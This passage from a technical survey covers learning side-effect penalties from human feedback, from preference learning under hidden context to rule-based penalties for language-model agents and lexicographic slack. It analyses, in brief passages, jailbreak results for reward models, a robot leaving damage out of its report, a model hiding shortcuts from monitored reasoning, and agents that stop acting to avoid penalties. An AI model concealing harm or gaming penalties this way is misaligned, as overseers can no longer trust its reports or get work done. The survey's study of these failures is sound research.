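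Assuming that R is known is riskier with clicks. A designer may have set the penalty for each step at 1, but a trainer in a hurry may mind each step as if it were 3. She would then prefer the dirty short route to the clean one unless d exceeded 12 on the designer's scale, and a robot that took R as correct would wrongly infer that she hardly minded dirt. Glazer and colleagues avoided the problem because their experts were agents trained on exactly the rewards in the model. Kim and colleagues also used artificial experts, but their method still learned a safe policy when they added random noise to the experts' actions.

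### Averaging over a hidden reason

The developers of a language model usually have millions of judgements from many people, and can't have each person judge again with the possible side effect removed. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied what happens when the reason for a judgement is missing from such data. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but isn't given to the learning algorithm, such as the identity of the person judging or which of two criteria she had in mind.

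Ordinary preference learning, which fits one score to all the comparisons, provably ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating another one. Suppose people judge the three routes by speed in 70% of comparisons and by the state of the rug in the other 30%. The extra steps lower their utility by 4 and a dirty rug lowers it by 20. People toss a coin when two routes tie on the criterion being used.

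| Route | Value judged on speed | Value judged on the rug | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −20 | −6 | 0.775 |
| 2 | −4 | 0 | −2.8 | 0.475 |
| 3 | −4 | −20 | −8.8 | 0.25 |

Route 1 beats route 2 in 70% of comparisons and route 3 in 85%, so its Borda count is 0.775 and preference learning picks it. Route 2 has the better average, but the comparisons record only how often people minded the rug, not how much.

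Collecting more comparisons wouldn't help. If the penalty for a dirty rug were 5 instead of 20, people would make the same choices, but route 1 would have the better average, at −1.5. No algorithm could distinguish the two cases using only the comparisons, which is why Siththaranjan and colleagues can prove that none always recovers the average. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate scoring model, has the same problem. It also follows the Borda count, according to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025). The ordinary method does rank options by their averages if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option, but a concern about rugs affects only the routes that cross one.

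Distributional preference learning gives each option a range of scores instead of a single number. In one version, the range is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the model fits both to the choices people made:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide curve indicates that people's judgements of an option conflict in a way its visible features don't explain.

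Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's comparisons of answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, after removing the label that said which criterion each worker had used. The answers themselves could explain 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two combined. The method thus detected that information was missing without being given the label.

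They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary scoring model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. With a distributional model's average scores, the figure rose to 32.1%. But when they ranked answers by a score near the bottom of each answer's range, it fell to 13.4%, and the model was still nearly as good as the ordinary one at recognising helpful answers (66.2% against 68.2%). A harmful answer that is also helpful gets a wide range of scores, so ranking by the low end of the range moves it down.

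This is useful evidence that traces of the hidden reason survive in ordinary preference data. But it doesn't recover the target of any one judgement, and being cautious wouldn't necessarily lead to the right route past a rug. Routes 1 and 2 are each best on one criterion and poor on the other, so both would get wide ranges, and the comparisons don't show which has the worse downside. Knowing the criterion also helped more than inferring it. A model trained only on the harmlessness judgements scored the harmful answer higher for just 3.7% of the jailbreaks, although it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness.

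More recent work looks for simple additions to the data that would make it more informative. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, consider an even split between two options. Everyone may be choosing at random, half may firmly prefer each option, or nobody may have a preference but the form required a choice. Anonymous choices look the same in all three cases. Asking the same people twice identifies firm preferences, because only people who hold them repeat their answers reliably. Letting people abstain identifies those who have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the two methods together are enough to separate the three cases, and confirm this on synthetic data.

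Repeated questions would reveal two trainers with opposite priorities. They would help less with a single trainer who thinks about speed on one occasion and the rug on the next, because her changing answers would look like random choice. The timing of her clicks may help more. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) proposes inferring what a person wants from when she corrects a robot as well as from the correction itself. A complaint as the robot turns off the short path suggests impatience, and one as the box touches the rug suggests concern for the rug, provided that the two moments are far enough apart. Researchers can also ask people directly. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), people give reasons for their preferences, and in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025), they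 label behaviour as safe or unsafe and also compare how well it served the task.

### Confident mistakes

All of these inferences rest on a model of how the trainer gives feedback, and if that model is wrong, the robot can become confident in something false. Its confidence depends even on the error rate it assumes. The three clicks that made it 89% confident about the rug would have made it 99% confident if it had assumed that the trainer errs 1% of the time, and only 62% confident if it had assumed 30%.

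Mistakes that aren't random are worse. If the trainer judges actions against the robot's recent behaviour, as people did in the experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues, she may approve of route 1 just after seeing route 3, even though she would accept six extra steps for a clean rug. But the robot treats her clicks as describing the route alone, so its probability for "slowness" rises from 0.333 to 0.818 and it chooses route 1 when she wanted route 2.

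The true explanation may also be missing from the list. Suppose she doesn't care about the rug, but routes 1 and 3 pass close to a lamp and she is afraid the box will knock it over. She disapproves of both and approves of route 2, exactly as if she minded the rug. After three rounds of the same answers about routes 1 and 2, the robot assigns 99.9% probability to the rug being the problem. Bayes' rule always divides all of the probability among the explanations on the list, even if none of them is true.

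Simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021) suggest that a wrong model of a person does more damage to reward inference than the person's own failings. Using the standard model of human error for people who erred in some other way did far more harm than the differences between kinds of irrationality. For example, a short-sighted person may head for a small reward because she hasn't noticed a larger one further off, and someone using the standard model would conclude that the larger one is worth little more to her. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that an arbitrarily small error in the model of the person can cause a large error in the inferred reward.

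Defenders of inference can point to two other results in that paper. Under an extra condition on how people act, the error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person, and in the paper's experiments the inferred reward kept improving as the model came closer to real behaviour. It therefore makes sense to improve the model of the trainer. The robot could interpret each click relative to its own recent behaviour, as COACH does. It could also measure the trainer's error rate first. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) estimates how reliable a person is from five pieces of feedback on each of four known rewards, before inferring anything new. The trainer could give this kind of feedback in an empty room, where speed is the only thing to judge.

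Random errors may do only limited damage. Gallego added false warnings to as many as half of the harmless steps, and the true score fell by an average of 15% across five test environments, because the language model learned to ignore warnings that didn't recur. In the box environment, one of the harder cases, the score fell from 43 to 35 once 10% of harmless steps drew a false warning. An agent that pushes the box into the corner also scores 35. An impatient trainer's complaints would be harder to filter out than random errors, since they recur every time the robot is slow.

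The correct explanation may be one the robot doesn't have, so the robot can check whether any explanation it does have fits the feedback well. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) describes a robot arm that estimates how well the features it knows about account for each push. When people corrected for a feature it didn't know about, the estimate was close to zero, and the robot could avoid drawing conclusions from the push. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a robot that also looks for the reason a correction doesn't fit. If a correction makes no sense near a laptop that somebody has moved, the robot tests whether it would have made sense at the laptop's old position, and updates what it knows about laptops accordingly.

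However, these checks catch only feedback that fits none of the explanations, and feedback from a trainer who worries about the lamp fits "rug" perfectly. The robot would have to tell concern for the lamp from concern for the rug, for instance by repeating route 1 with the rug rolled up. That route would then be both fast and clean, so all three explanations predict approval. Two disapprovals in a row would have only a 1 in 100 chance under any of them, so the robot would have good reason to look for a fourth explanation.

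## The case for asking about side effects separately

A robot that must infer the reason for each disapproval needs varied routes and a good model of the trainer, and it can still become confident in the wrong explanation. Some researchers prefer to remove the ambiguity when they collect the feedback. They leave the task reward as the designer wrote it, ask the trainer only whether an action did any harm, and use her answers only to learn the side-effect penalty.

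If the robot asks whether route 3 did any harm, an impatient trainer who doesn't care about the rug will say no, while one who minds the rug will say yes. With an ordinary click, both would disapprove. The answer still doesn't show how many extra steps the trainer would accept to keep the rug clean, so someone has to decide how to weigh the penalty against the task.

### Asking only about harm

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, introduced a method of this kind, which they developed further in their 2022 paper. The robot starts with a model that covers everything it needs for its task but nothing about side effects. It picks a state and an action at random, asks a person to approve or disapprove of that action in that state, and repeats this without asking about the same pair twice. Each answer becomes a penalty:

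R_N(s, a) = 0 if the person approves, and k if she disapproves

where k is the same for every disapproval. The robot then trains a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate the penalty for pairs it didn't ask about. Finally, it plans again, looking for the policy with the lowest expected penalty among those that do the task well enough. The task reward and the robot's model of how its actions move it around stay the same throughout.

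Keeping the two kinds of disapproval apart protects the robot's model of its task, and Saisubramanian and colleagues add a practical reason. A designer who changes the reward function of a robot already in use has to test the whole system again in case the change has introduced new risks, and may have to take the robot out of service meanwhile. They also expect users to find the trade-off easier to understand and control when the two objectives are separate. A wrong penalty can still misdirect the robot, but the designer can delete it and restore the original behaviour, which is much harder when a single score covers both objectives.

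All of this assumes that the person answers only about side effects. How much damage an impatient trainer does depends on what information the random forest can use. Suppose the robot pushes the box at every step, the rug is three pushes wide, k is 10, and the forest knows only the type of floor. The trainer always disapproves of pushing the box over the rug, and she also disapproves of a share e of the harmless pushes. The forest averages her answers, so each push over bare floor gets a penalty of 10e:

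Route 1: 7 × 10e + 3 × 10 = 70e + 30

Route 2: 14 × 10e = 140e

Route 2, the clean route, has the lower penalty unless e, the share of harmless pushes she complains about, is more than 3/7 (about 43%). The forest can't attribute her impatience to route 2 because its inputs don't include the route. If they included the robot's position, route 2 would look more harmful once she complained about just over a fifth of the pushes on it, assuming she never complained about bare floor on route 1. Using few features therefore makes the robot fairly resistant to a trainer's lapses, though the feature that matters may be missing.

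### Experiments with boxes and puddles

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks, each with five layouts on a 15-by-15 grid. In the box-pushing task, every action took one unit of time. Pushing the box over one kind of surface caused a severe side effect with a penalty of 10, and over another, a mild one with a penalty of 5. In the driving task, each move carried a penalty of 2 if the car went slowly and 1 if it went fast. Driving fast through a puddle carried a side-effect penalty of 5, or 10 if a pedestrian was nearby.

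A simulated person answered the questions and complained only about side effects. The experiments therefore show what the method can do with such answers, but not whether real people would give them.

The simulated person was either strict, disapproving of every side effect, or lenient, disapproving only of severe ones. The researchers allowed up to 7,000 queries, but with strict approval 500 were enough to reduce side effects substantially. Lenient approval worked less well because it gave the robot no information about mild side effects. Where the layout allowed the robot to avoid every side effect, doing so typically added no more than 15% to the expected cost of the task.

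Under strict approval, mild and severe side effects both get the penalty k, so the robot can't tell them apart. This hurt its performance in layouts where every path did some damage. Suppose one path crosses three severe squares, for a true penalty of 30, and another crosses four mild ones, for a true penalty of 20. After strict approval with k at 10, the robot estimates the penalties as 30 and 40 and takes the more harmful path. Under lenient approval, the robot would choose correctly here, but it would ignore mild damage even when it could easily avoid it.

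The robot needed fewer samples when the person watched it work, stopped it whenever it was about to do something unacceptable, and named a better action. The robot then treated every action in that state except the named one as harmful. It could also learn from demonstrations, though less reliably, by assuming that its own plan would have done harm wherever the person chose differently. Both kinds of feedback bring back the ambiguity that a separate channel is supposed to remove. A real person might correct the robot for being slow, or demonstrate route 2 out of habit, and the robot would conclude that its own route was harmful. The simulated person's corrections were always about side effects, which probably made them look more useful than they would be in practice.

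The researchers also compared their method with a weighted sum adapted from earlier work by Krakovna and colleagues. The agent maximised the task reward minus 0.8 times the estimated side effects, the weight that had given the best trade-off in training. With a penalty learned from queries, the weighted sum performed poorly however many queries the agent made. With a perfect model of the side effects, it did much better and sometimes came close to an agent that knew every penalty from the start. The weighted sum seems to have been more sensitive than the researchers' method to errors in the learned penalty. But the comparison is not evidence for asking about side effects separately, because both agents had learned from separate feedback.

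### When the robot has no information about the rug

Accurate answers are not enough if the robot can't connect them with the right feature of the world. A designer who didn't think about rugs when writing the task reward may also have left them out of the robot's description of the room. Saisubramanian and colleagues tested the effect of such an omission by removing the type of surface from the features available to the random forest, leaving only whether the robot was pushing the box. Because the same push could be harmful in one place and harmless in another, the answers appeared to contradict one another, and the robot became worse at avoiding side effects.

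Suppose a fifth of the pushes that the robot asks about are over the rug, and k is 10. The forest can't distinguish one push from another, so it gives them all the average penalty of 2. Route 1 has 10 pushes and a total penalty of 20, while route 2 has 14 pushes and a total penalty of 28. The robot takes route 1, the dirty one, because it now seems better for both objectives. The side-effect penalty effectively penalizes slowness a second time, even though the trainer judged progress and side effects separately.

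In the driving task, the researchers gave the forest only the car's speed as input. It could learn that driving fast was harmful on average, but not that the harm occurred only at puddles. A car with that penalty must either splash people or drive slowly even on dry roads.

The method also can't handle harm that depends on a whole sequence of actions and can't be divided into a penalty for each one. For example, twenty trips over a rug may wear a track in it even though a single trip leaves no mark. In cases like these, and when the rug covers the entire floor, Saisubramanian and colleagues suggest that the person change the room, such as by removing the rug, instead of teaching the robot.

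### One label for many steps

Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, let the evaluator watch a whole run and then label each segment as safe or unsafe, so that people don't have to judge isolated actions. Their algorithm, Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), assumes that the designer knows the task reward and the cap on side effects, but not which actions count towards the cap.

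A segment counts as unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe moment. The researchers chose this rule because they thought people would be less consistent if they had to count unsafe moments or rely on a general impression. The rule also suits a separate feedback channel for side effects, since a trainer applying it has no reason to consider how well the task is going.

The algorithm then has to work out which moments made a segment unsafe. If p(s, a) is the probability that action a is safe in state s, the probability that a segment of n steps is safe is

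p(s₁, a₁) × p(s₂, a₂) × … × p(sₙ, aₙ)

In principle, the algorithm could look for the values of p that best explain the labels. But their product shrinks towards zero in long segments, which makes training unstable. If each of a hundred steps has a 95% chance of being safe, the chance that all of them are safe is less than 1%.

Chirra and colleagues use a cruder approach. They give every step its segment's label and train a neural network to predict that label from the step alone. Unsafe steps always get the correct label, because any segment containing one is unsafe. Safe steps get a mixture of labels, depending on what else happened in the segment. The best estimate of a step's safety is the share of its appearances that were in safe segments, and the algorithm treats the step as unsafe if that share is below one half.

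Suppose the robot makes ten runs, six over the rug and four around it, and the trainer gives each whole run a single label.

| Place | Safe runs | Unsafe runs | Estimated safety | Classified as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | 6 | 0.4 | unsafe |
| Floor just before the rug | 0 | 6 | 0 | unsafe |
| Rug | 0 | 6 | 0 | unsafe |
| Floor on the way around | 4 | 0 | 1 | safe |

The algorithm classifies the rug correctly but misclassifies the starting point as unsafe, only because most runs from there went on to cross the rug. Ten more runs around the rug would raise the starting point's estimate to 14/20, or 0.7, and correct the mistake. The floor just before the rug would still count as unsafe, since the robot goes there only on its way to the rug. That would be a problem only if another job required the robot to stand there.

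With enough feedback, these mistakes are all on the side of caution. Chirra and colleagues prove that a policy that keeps the learned penalty within the cap also keeps the true penalty within it. However, the robot may avoid harmless places, and only labels on single steps are guaranteed to prevent this.

Researchers tested RLSF on 11 benchmark tasks for simulated robots and on some driving scenarios. In seven of the 11 tasks, RLSF earned at least about 80% of the return that a standard algorithm earned in its best run when it was given the true penalties. In one task, a simulated runner had a speed limit, and the evaluator gave each whole run a single label. The researchers also compared RLSF with two methods that imitate good runs and avoid bad ones. One method defined a good run by both progress and safety, while the other used safety alone and kept the task reward separate.

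| Method | Return | Steps that broke the limit |
|---|---|---|
| True penalties known (best run) | 2,787 | 0.42% |
| RLSF | 2,113 | 0.06% |
| Imitation, progress and safety combined | 257 | 0% |
| Imitation, safety separate | 3,032 | 59.4% |

The combined definition produced a runner that kept to the limit but hardly ran. Separating the two signals doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. The other imitation method kept safety separate, and its runner broke the limit more often than not. So much of RLSF's advantage must come from how it learns and uses the penalty. RLSF also used less feedback than the imitation methods, which received a label for every run.

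A separate penalty can also be reused with other robots. Chirra and colleagues learned penalties with a simple simulated robot, leaving out any information about its body, and then used them to train a different robot, Doggo, from scratch. When Doggo had to move in a circle without leaving a permitted area, it broke the rule on 0.18% of steps with the learned penalty and 0.63% with the true one, though its return was lower with the learned penalty (2.00 against 2.69). A single approval score would have been harder to reuse, because it would have included judgments of how well the first robot moved.

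This result is more encouraging than Qadri and colleagues' finding that constraints learned from demonstrations may not suit a different machine. The kind of feedback may explain the difference. A demonstrator avoids unsafe situations and also those where her own machine could no longer prevent an accident, while the evaluator here marked only the unsafe moments.

Labelling whole runs isn't always possible. Chirra and colleagues had to collect a label for every step in the driving scenarios and in tasks with small obstacles that the robot touched only briefly. An untrained driver was so dangerous that every long segment would have been unsafe, leaving the algorithm no safe examples for comparison. A script with access to the true penalties supplied all the labels, and the researchers acknowledge that real people would make more mistakes.

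### Fewer and better questions

Asking a separate question takes more of the trainer's time than using a click she would have made anyway. Five hundred queries is a lot for a room of 225 squares, especially when the penalty depends only on whether the robot is pushing the box and which of three kinds of surface it is on. That makes six combinations, and a robot that asks at random mostly asks about ones it already understands.

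Chirra and colleagues reduce the number of queries by showing the evaluator a run only if it contains enough states that no earlier run has covered. New states become rarer as training goes on, so the queries gradually stop. In their tests, this method took about 1,950 queries on average and worked better than several other ways of using 2,000.

Anand and Saisubramanian let the robot choose which states to ask about and what kind of feedback to request. The robot groups similar states and asks more about the groups where recent feedback has contradicted its predictions. It chooses among approvals, corrections, demonstrations and other formats based on how much it has learned from each, how much effort each takes and how likely the person is to respond. In simulation, the robot needed more queries to learn about side effects from approvals alone than from corrections, but approvals worked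 considerably better when combined with corrections. This suggests asking a simple yes-or-no question about most states and saving the more demanding requests for the difficult ones.

The box-pushing robot could avoid dirtying the floor by wrapping the box first, which took one step. With the adaptive method, it finished the task at an average cost of 46.2, compared with 39.8 for a robot that ignored side effects. The simulated person again gave accurate feedback, so the savings might be smaller with someone who gets tired or careless.

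### Rules in place of people

Asking people even well-chosen questions would be too slow for training a language-model agent on thousands of long jobs. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, July 2026) keeps the two signals separate but takes both from the software environment. An outcome reward shows whether the agent completed the job, and fixed rules determine whether each action was acceptable. Because the signal about side effects comes from rules rather than people, there is no disapproval to interpret.

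The rules include checking a precondition before acting, reading a file before changing it, and not repeating a request that someone has just refused. Breaking them often has no effect on whether the job succeeds, and may even make success more likely. For example, an agent that phones someone outside business hours may settle a dispute sooner. Some of these breaches do no damage, but like a side effect such as a dirty rug, they aren't counted in a reward based only on the outcome.

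At each step, a program evaluates the state of the environment and the agent's chosen action. If the action breaks a rule, the program applies a penalty, −λ, to the text of that action. If the action meets an obligation, such as carrying out a required check, the program gives a credit, +β.

Li and Shi train the agent by having it attempt the same job several times and comparing the attempts. The usual formula for how strongly to reinforce an attempt is

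advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, every reward equals the average and the agent learns nothing from the outcome. But some failed attempts usually break more rules than others, so the agent can still learn from the penalties.

Li and Shi normalise the outcome reward and the rule-based signal separately, each with its own average and standard deviation, and then add them. To see why, suppose the robot makes four attempts at moving the box. It gets a reward of 1 for delivering the box and a penalty of 0.1 for dirtying the rug. For simplicity, the penalty applies to the whole attempt.

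| Attempt | Box | Rug | Added, then normalised | Normalised separately, then added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | delivered | dirty | 0.90 | 0 |
| 2 | delivered | clean | 1.09 | 2 |
| 3 | not delivered | dirty | −1.09 | −2 |
| 4 | not delivered | clean | −0.90 | 0 |

If the designer adds the rewards first, the small penalty nearly disappears, and training reinforces the dirty delivery almost as strongly as the clean one. With separate normalisation, only the clean delivery gets a positive score. The result would be the same with a penalty of 0.01 or 10, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the units. But the final score is still a sum with equal weights, and a dirty delivery now scores no higher than leaving the box where it was. The designer still has to decide how much each signal should matter.

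### Fewer harmful commands

Li and Shi first tried this on simulated system-administration and customer-service jobs. Agents trained only on outcomes learned to do the jobs but broke rules in nearly every attempt. Agents trained with the added signal broke rules in almost none of their attempts, and their success rate remained high. This held for models with 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters.

They then used TerminalBench, a benchmark in which an agent runs real commands on a computer and can do damage, such as deleting files or a database. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model five times under each condition.

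| | Outcome reward and penalty | Outcome reward alone |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs completed | 9.7% | 12.2% |
| Violations per episode | 0.66 | 3.71 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 13 | about 4 |

Violations fell by more than 80%, while the difference in completed jobs was well within the variation between training runs. The agent took about three times as many productive actions, so it hadn't become safer by doing less. This is the clearest evidence that a separate penalty can change an agent's side effects without changing how often it succeeds.

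However, both agents failed at about nine jobs in ten, so there was little success for the penalty to reduce. A more capable agent might rely on some of the forbidden shortcuts to succeed, in which case avoiding violations would make it succeed less often. Li and Shi expect the benefit to persist in stronger models, but have not yet tested this.

A software-repair experiment shows the same limitation more starkly. An agent with 8 billion parameters fixed essentially none of the bugs, so it learned nothing from the outcome reward and took about 1.5 productive actions per attempt throughout training. With the rule-based signal, the number rose to 6.5 in one training run and 11.4 in another, although the agent still fixed no bugs. Part of the increase was inevitable, because the signal included credit for running tests and making edits. But the agent also made fewer untested edits and repeated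 fewer failed commands, behaviors that only the penalty discouraged.

### The inaction trap

A penalty for side effects can't replace the task reward, because a robot whose only incentive is to keep the rug clean does best by leaving the box alone. Li and Shi call this the "inaction trap". They demonstrated it by training a model with 30 billion parameters to prove theorems, with a computer checking the proofs. When the only signal was a penalty for steps that produced errors, the model could avoid errors by not attempting a proof, and its success rate fell to almost zero in all three training runs.

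When the model got credit for progress, but still no reward for finished proofs, two of the three runs collapsed and the third reached perfect success. None of the runs without a penalty collapsed, even when the model could collect the credit for steps that didn't help. The penalty therefore caused the collapses, and a modest incentive to act didn't always prevent them.

Li and Shi draw several practical rules from these experiments. The most relevant here is to penalize specific bad actions and never a lack of progress, because the easiest way to avoid a penalty for unproductive steps is to take no steps. For the box-pushing robot, the penalty should apply to pushing the box over the rug, while the task reward should discourage slowness. Penalizing slowness as well would bring complaints about speed back into feedback meant for damage, and would give the robot a reason to stand still.

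The outcome reward should remain the agent's main reason to act, and each penalty should come with a credit for the acceptable alternative. Without that credit, the agent learned good behaviour more slowly and less reliably. The alternative also has to be something the agent will try. In one test, the agent had to read an access file and request permission before changing a protected file, and if it skipped either step, the change silently failed. Agents trained on rewards alone never discovered this procedure, even when their instructions described it, but a single demonstration was enough to teach them.

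### What rules leave out

Rules remove the ambiguity of a click only for damage that somebody has anticipated. Li and Shi chose their penalties by hand from knowledge of each domain, and a designer who hadn't thought about rugs wouldn't have written a rule about them. General rules may help. In one set of file-handling tasks, Li and Shi replaced all their handwritten rules with three that relied only on error codes and on whether a tool reads, changes, checks or submits something, and the agent learned almost as efficiently. But it couldn't have learned from rules this general which files the user cared about.

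The problem was worse in a test based on airline customer service, where success depended on making the change that a particular customer wanted. Agents trained with general rules, such as confirming before making a change, stopped acting within a few rounds of training, since they could comply by never making the risky changes. Rules based on the airline's own policies prevented this, but agents trained with them did no better on average than agents trained on outcomes alone. The policies specified which changes were allowed, but the agent still had to work out which one the customer wanted.

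When no one can write a rule, a model can judge the agent's actions instead. Li and Shi tried this in a customer-service task, using the same model as both agent and judge. The judge caught every violation, and only about 6% of the violations it reported were false alarms, but training on its verdicts had little effect. The agent completed no jobs and committed 0.94 violations per episode, compared with 0.38 for an agent trained on the rules.

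Human trainers would presumably raise more false alarms than that, so their answers can't simply replace the rules in this kind of training. Saisubramanian et al. and Chirra et al. instead combine many human answers into a learned penalty before the agent acts on it. Averaging removes some random mistakes but not systematic ones, and an agent that optimises hard against a learned penalty may find the places where the penalty is wrong.

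### Penalizing the right behaviour

A separate penalty can also correctly identify the harm and still penalise the wrong behaviour. Suppose the trainer is out of the room and relies on the robot to report any damage. If she disapproves whenever it reports a dirty rug, it can earn her approval by taking route 2, or by taking route 1 and leaving the rug out of its report. Her objection is clear, but her disapproval penalises only the act of reporting the dirty rug, not the act of dirtying it.

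A developer could make the same mistake with a language model that writes out its reasoning before it acts. If the developer penalised harmful shortcuts in the written reasoning, the model could avoid the penalty by no longer mentioning the shortcuts it took. Its reasoning would then look better even if its behaviour hadn't improved, and anyone monitoring the reasoning would find the shortcuts harder to detect.

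## The case for ranking or capping objectives instead of adding them

The simplest way to use a learned side-effect penalty is to multiply it by a weight and subtract it from the task reward. The robot then optimises a single number again, which undoes much of the benefit of collecting the two kinds of feedback separately. Researchers who favour ranking or capping therefore keep the objectives apart while the robot plans.

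The best argument for ranking or capping objectives is that it limits how much a mistaken penalty can hurt task performance. Say the robot has wrongly learned a penalty of 20 for pushing the box through a doorway on the short path. With a weight of 1, it will go up to 20 steps out of its way to avoid the doorway. If the designer had allowed it at most 4 extra steps to avoid side effects, the same mistake could add no more than 4 steps. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that methods that combine the objectives into one number may not guarantee anything about how well the agent does its task.

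Weights are also hard to choose. Because time and cleaning come in different units, a weight works like an exchange rate, and the designer has to revise it whenever either scale changes. If she doubles only the penalty for each step, a dirty rug is worth half as many steps as before. Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023) add, in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, that summing objectives doesn't protect priorities, since a lower-priority objective can still dominate if its rewards are large enough. A designer who ranks the objectives also has to choose a number, but she can state it in the units of the task, such as four extra steps.

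### Putting the task first, with some slack

Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015) introduced the usual model for this in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*. Their example was a car that can drive itself only on some roads, and whose owner wants to save both time and the effort of driving by hand. A strict ranking with time first would reject an effortless route that took one second longer than the fastest one. Slack lets the car choose a slightly slower route if it saves a lot of effort. The ranking can also depend on the situation. When the driver is tired, the car puts self-driving roads first and allows no slack.

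An ordinary Markov decision process has one reward function. A lexicographic one has an ordered list, R₁, R₂ and so on, with a slack δ for every objective except the last. For the box-pushing robot, R₁ is the task reward and R₂ is the side-effect penalty with its sign reversed. The robot first plans for the task alone and works out Q₁(s, a), the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and then does the task as well as possible. Next, it discards every action that falls too far short of the best one, which leaves the set

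A₂(s) = {a : max Q₁(s, a′) − Q₁(s, a) ≤ η}

The maximum is over all actions a′ available in state s, and η is the most the robot may lose on a single action. Finally, it looks for the policy with the lowest expected side-effect penalty among those that use only the remaining actions.

If η is zero, side effects only break ties, so the robot would consider the rug only if somebody blocked route 1. It would then prefer route 2 to route 3.

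### Estimating how much slack the robot needs

Saisubramanian and colleagues give a simple algorithm for finding the slack, which the robot can run once it has learned which actions cause side effects:

1. Plan for the task alone and record the expected cost.
2. Disable every action that causes a side effect.
3. Plan for the task again with the actions that are left. If the robot can no longer complete the task, return an infinite slack.
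4. Otherwise, return the difference between the two costs.

Without discounting, the best route past the rug costs 10, and the best route with the rug out of bounds costs 14, so the slack is 4. Saisubramanian and colleagues prove that the algorithm returns the smallest slack that lets the robot avoid side effects entirely, if it knows which actions cause them and solves both planning problems exactly.

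Keeping the rug clean may take more slack than the trainer wants to allow. If the clean route took 100 steps, the algorithm would return a slack of 90, and Saisubramanian and colleagues leave it to the user to set a lower figure if that is too much. In their example, an agent with a slack of 50% of the task's value avoids side effects completely, while one with half that slack incurs a penalty of 3. Many users would accept that penalty to get the task done better, but the algorithm doesn't consider the trade. The robot will also use all of its slack for even a tiny improvement, so with a slack of 4 it will take four extra steps to save the rug from a single speck.

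When every route does some damage, the estimate is infinite and so unusable. For those layouts, Saisubramanian and colleagues set the slack at 15% of the task's expected cost, because the estimates in their other layouts were typically no higher than that. The figure is based on their test rooms, and there is no particular reason to use it elsewhere. In the room with the rug, where the task's expected cost is 10, it gives a slack of 1.5. With that slack, a robot that must commit to one route can't take a detour that adds 4, so it crosses the rug just as it would with no slack.

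They also varied the slack from 40% to 100% of the estimate in layouts with avoidable side effects. As the slack grew, the average side-effect penalty tended to fall, while the average cost of the task hardly changed. This suggests that the layouts offered ways to avoid part of the damage that added little to the task's cost. With a single rug and a single detour, the robot can only avoid all of the damage or none of it. At 40% the slack would be 1.6, and the robot would keep crossing the rug until the slack reached the full 4.

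### Dividing the slack among the steps

The slack δ limits the total loss on the task, but the robot chooses one action at a time, and the set A₂(s) depends on the loss η allowed for each. Wray and colleagues set

η = (1 − γ)δ

where γ is the discount factor. A robot that lost η on every step would lose η + γη + γ²η + … in total, which adds up to η / (1 − γ), or δ. The total loss can therefore never exceed the slack. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, show that no tighter bound holds in general. Their example has one state and two actions, one of which always earns η more than the other, and an agent that keeps choosing the worse action loses exactly η / (1 − γ).

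But a detour usually involves one large loss and no others. With γ at 0.95, the total penalty is about 8.03 for the ten steps of route 1 and about 10.25 for the fourteen steps of route 2, the clean route, a difference of 2.22. The robot takes this whole loss at the fork, when it turns away from the short path, and every later step along route 2 is the best one available. A slack of 2.22 is just enough for the detour, but the formula allows only 5% of it, or 0.11, on any one step. The robot therefore rules out the turn towards route 2 and drives over the rug.

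Increasing the slack doesn't solve the problem. To get an allowance of 2.22 at the fork, the designer would have to set the slack to about 44, which is more than the robot could lose by any behaviour, since standing still forever would lose only 20. Waiting for one step at the fork loses about 0.60, which is within the allowance, so the robot could wait at every step, keep the rug perfectly clean and never deliver the box. If later steps count as much as earlier ones, γ is 1 and the formula gives an allowance of zero, however large the slack.

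Wray and colleagues describe their formula as a worst-case guarantee that designers can relax in practice. In the same year, two of them published a stronger criticism with Luis Pineda. They found that a policy computed from allowances for each state can be arbitrarily worse than the best one, according to *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs* (Miura, Wray and Zilberstein, 2022).

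### One slack for the whole policy

Pineda and his co-authors also proposed fixing this by applying the slack once, to the expected cost of the whole policy from its starting point. The robot first plans for the task objective only and records the lowest expected cost. It then minimises side effects over all policies whose expected task cost is no more than that amount plus δ. If there is a third objective, the robot limits the second in the same way and continues down the list.

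For the three routes, let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the probabilities of taking each one. Ignoring discounting again, the second stage is to minimise the chance of a dirty rug, x₁ + x₃, subject to

10x₁ + 14x₂ + 14x₃ ≤ 10 + δ

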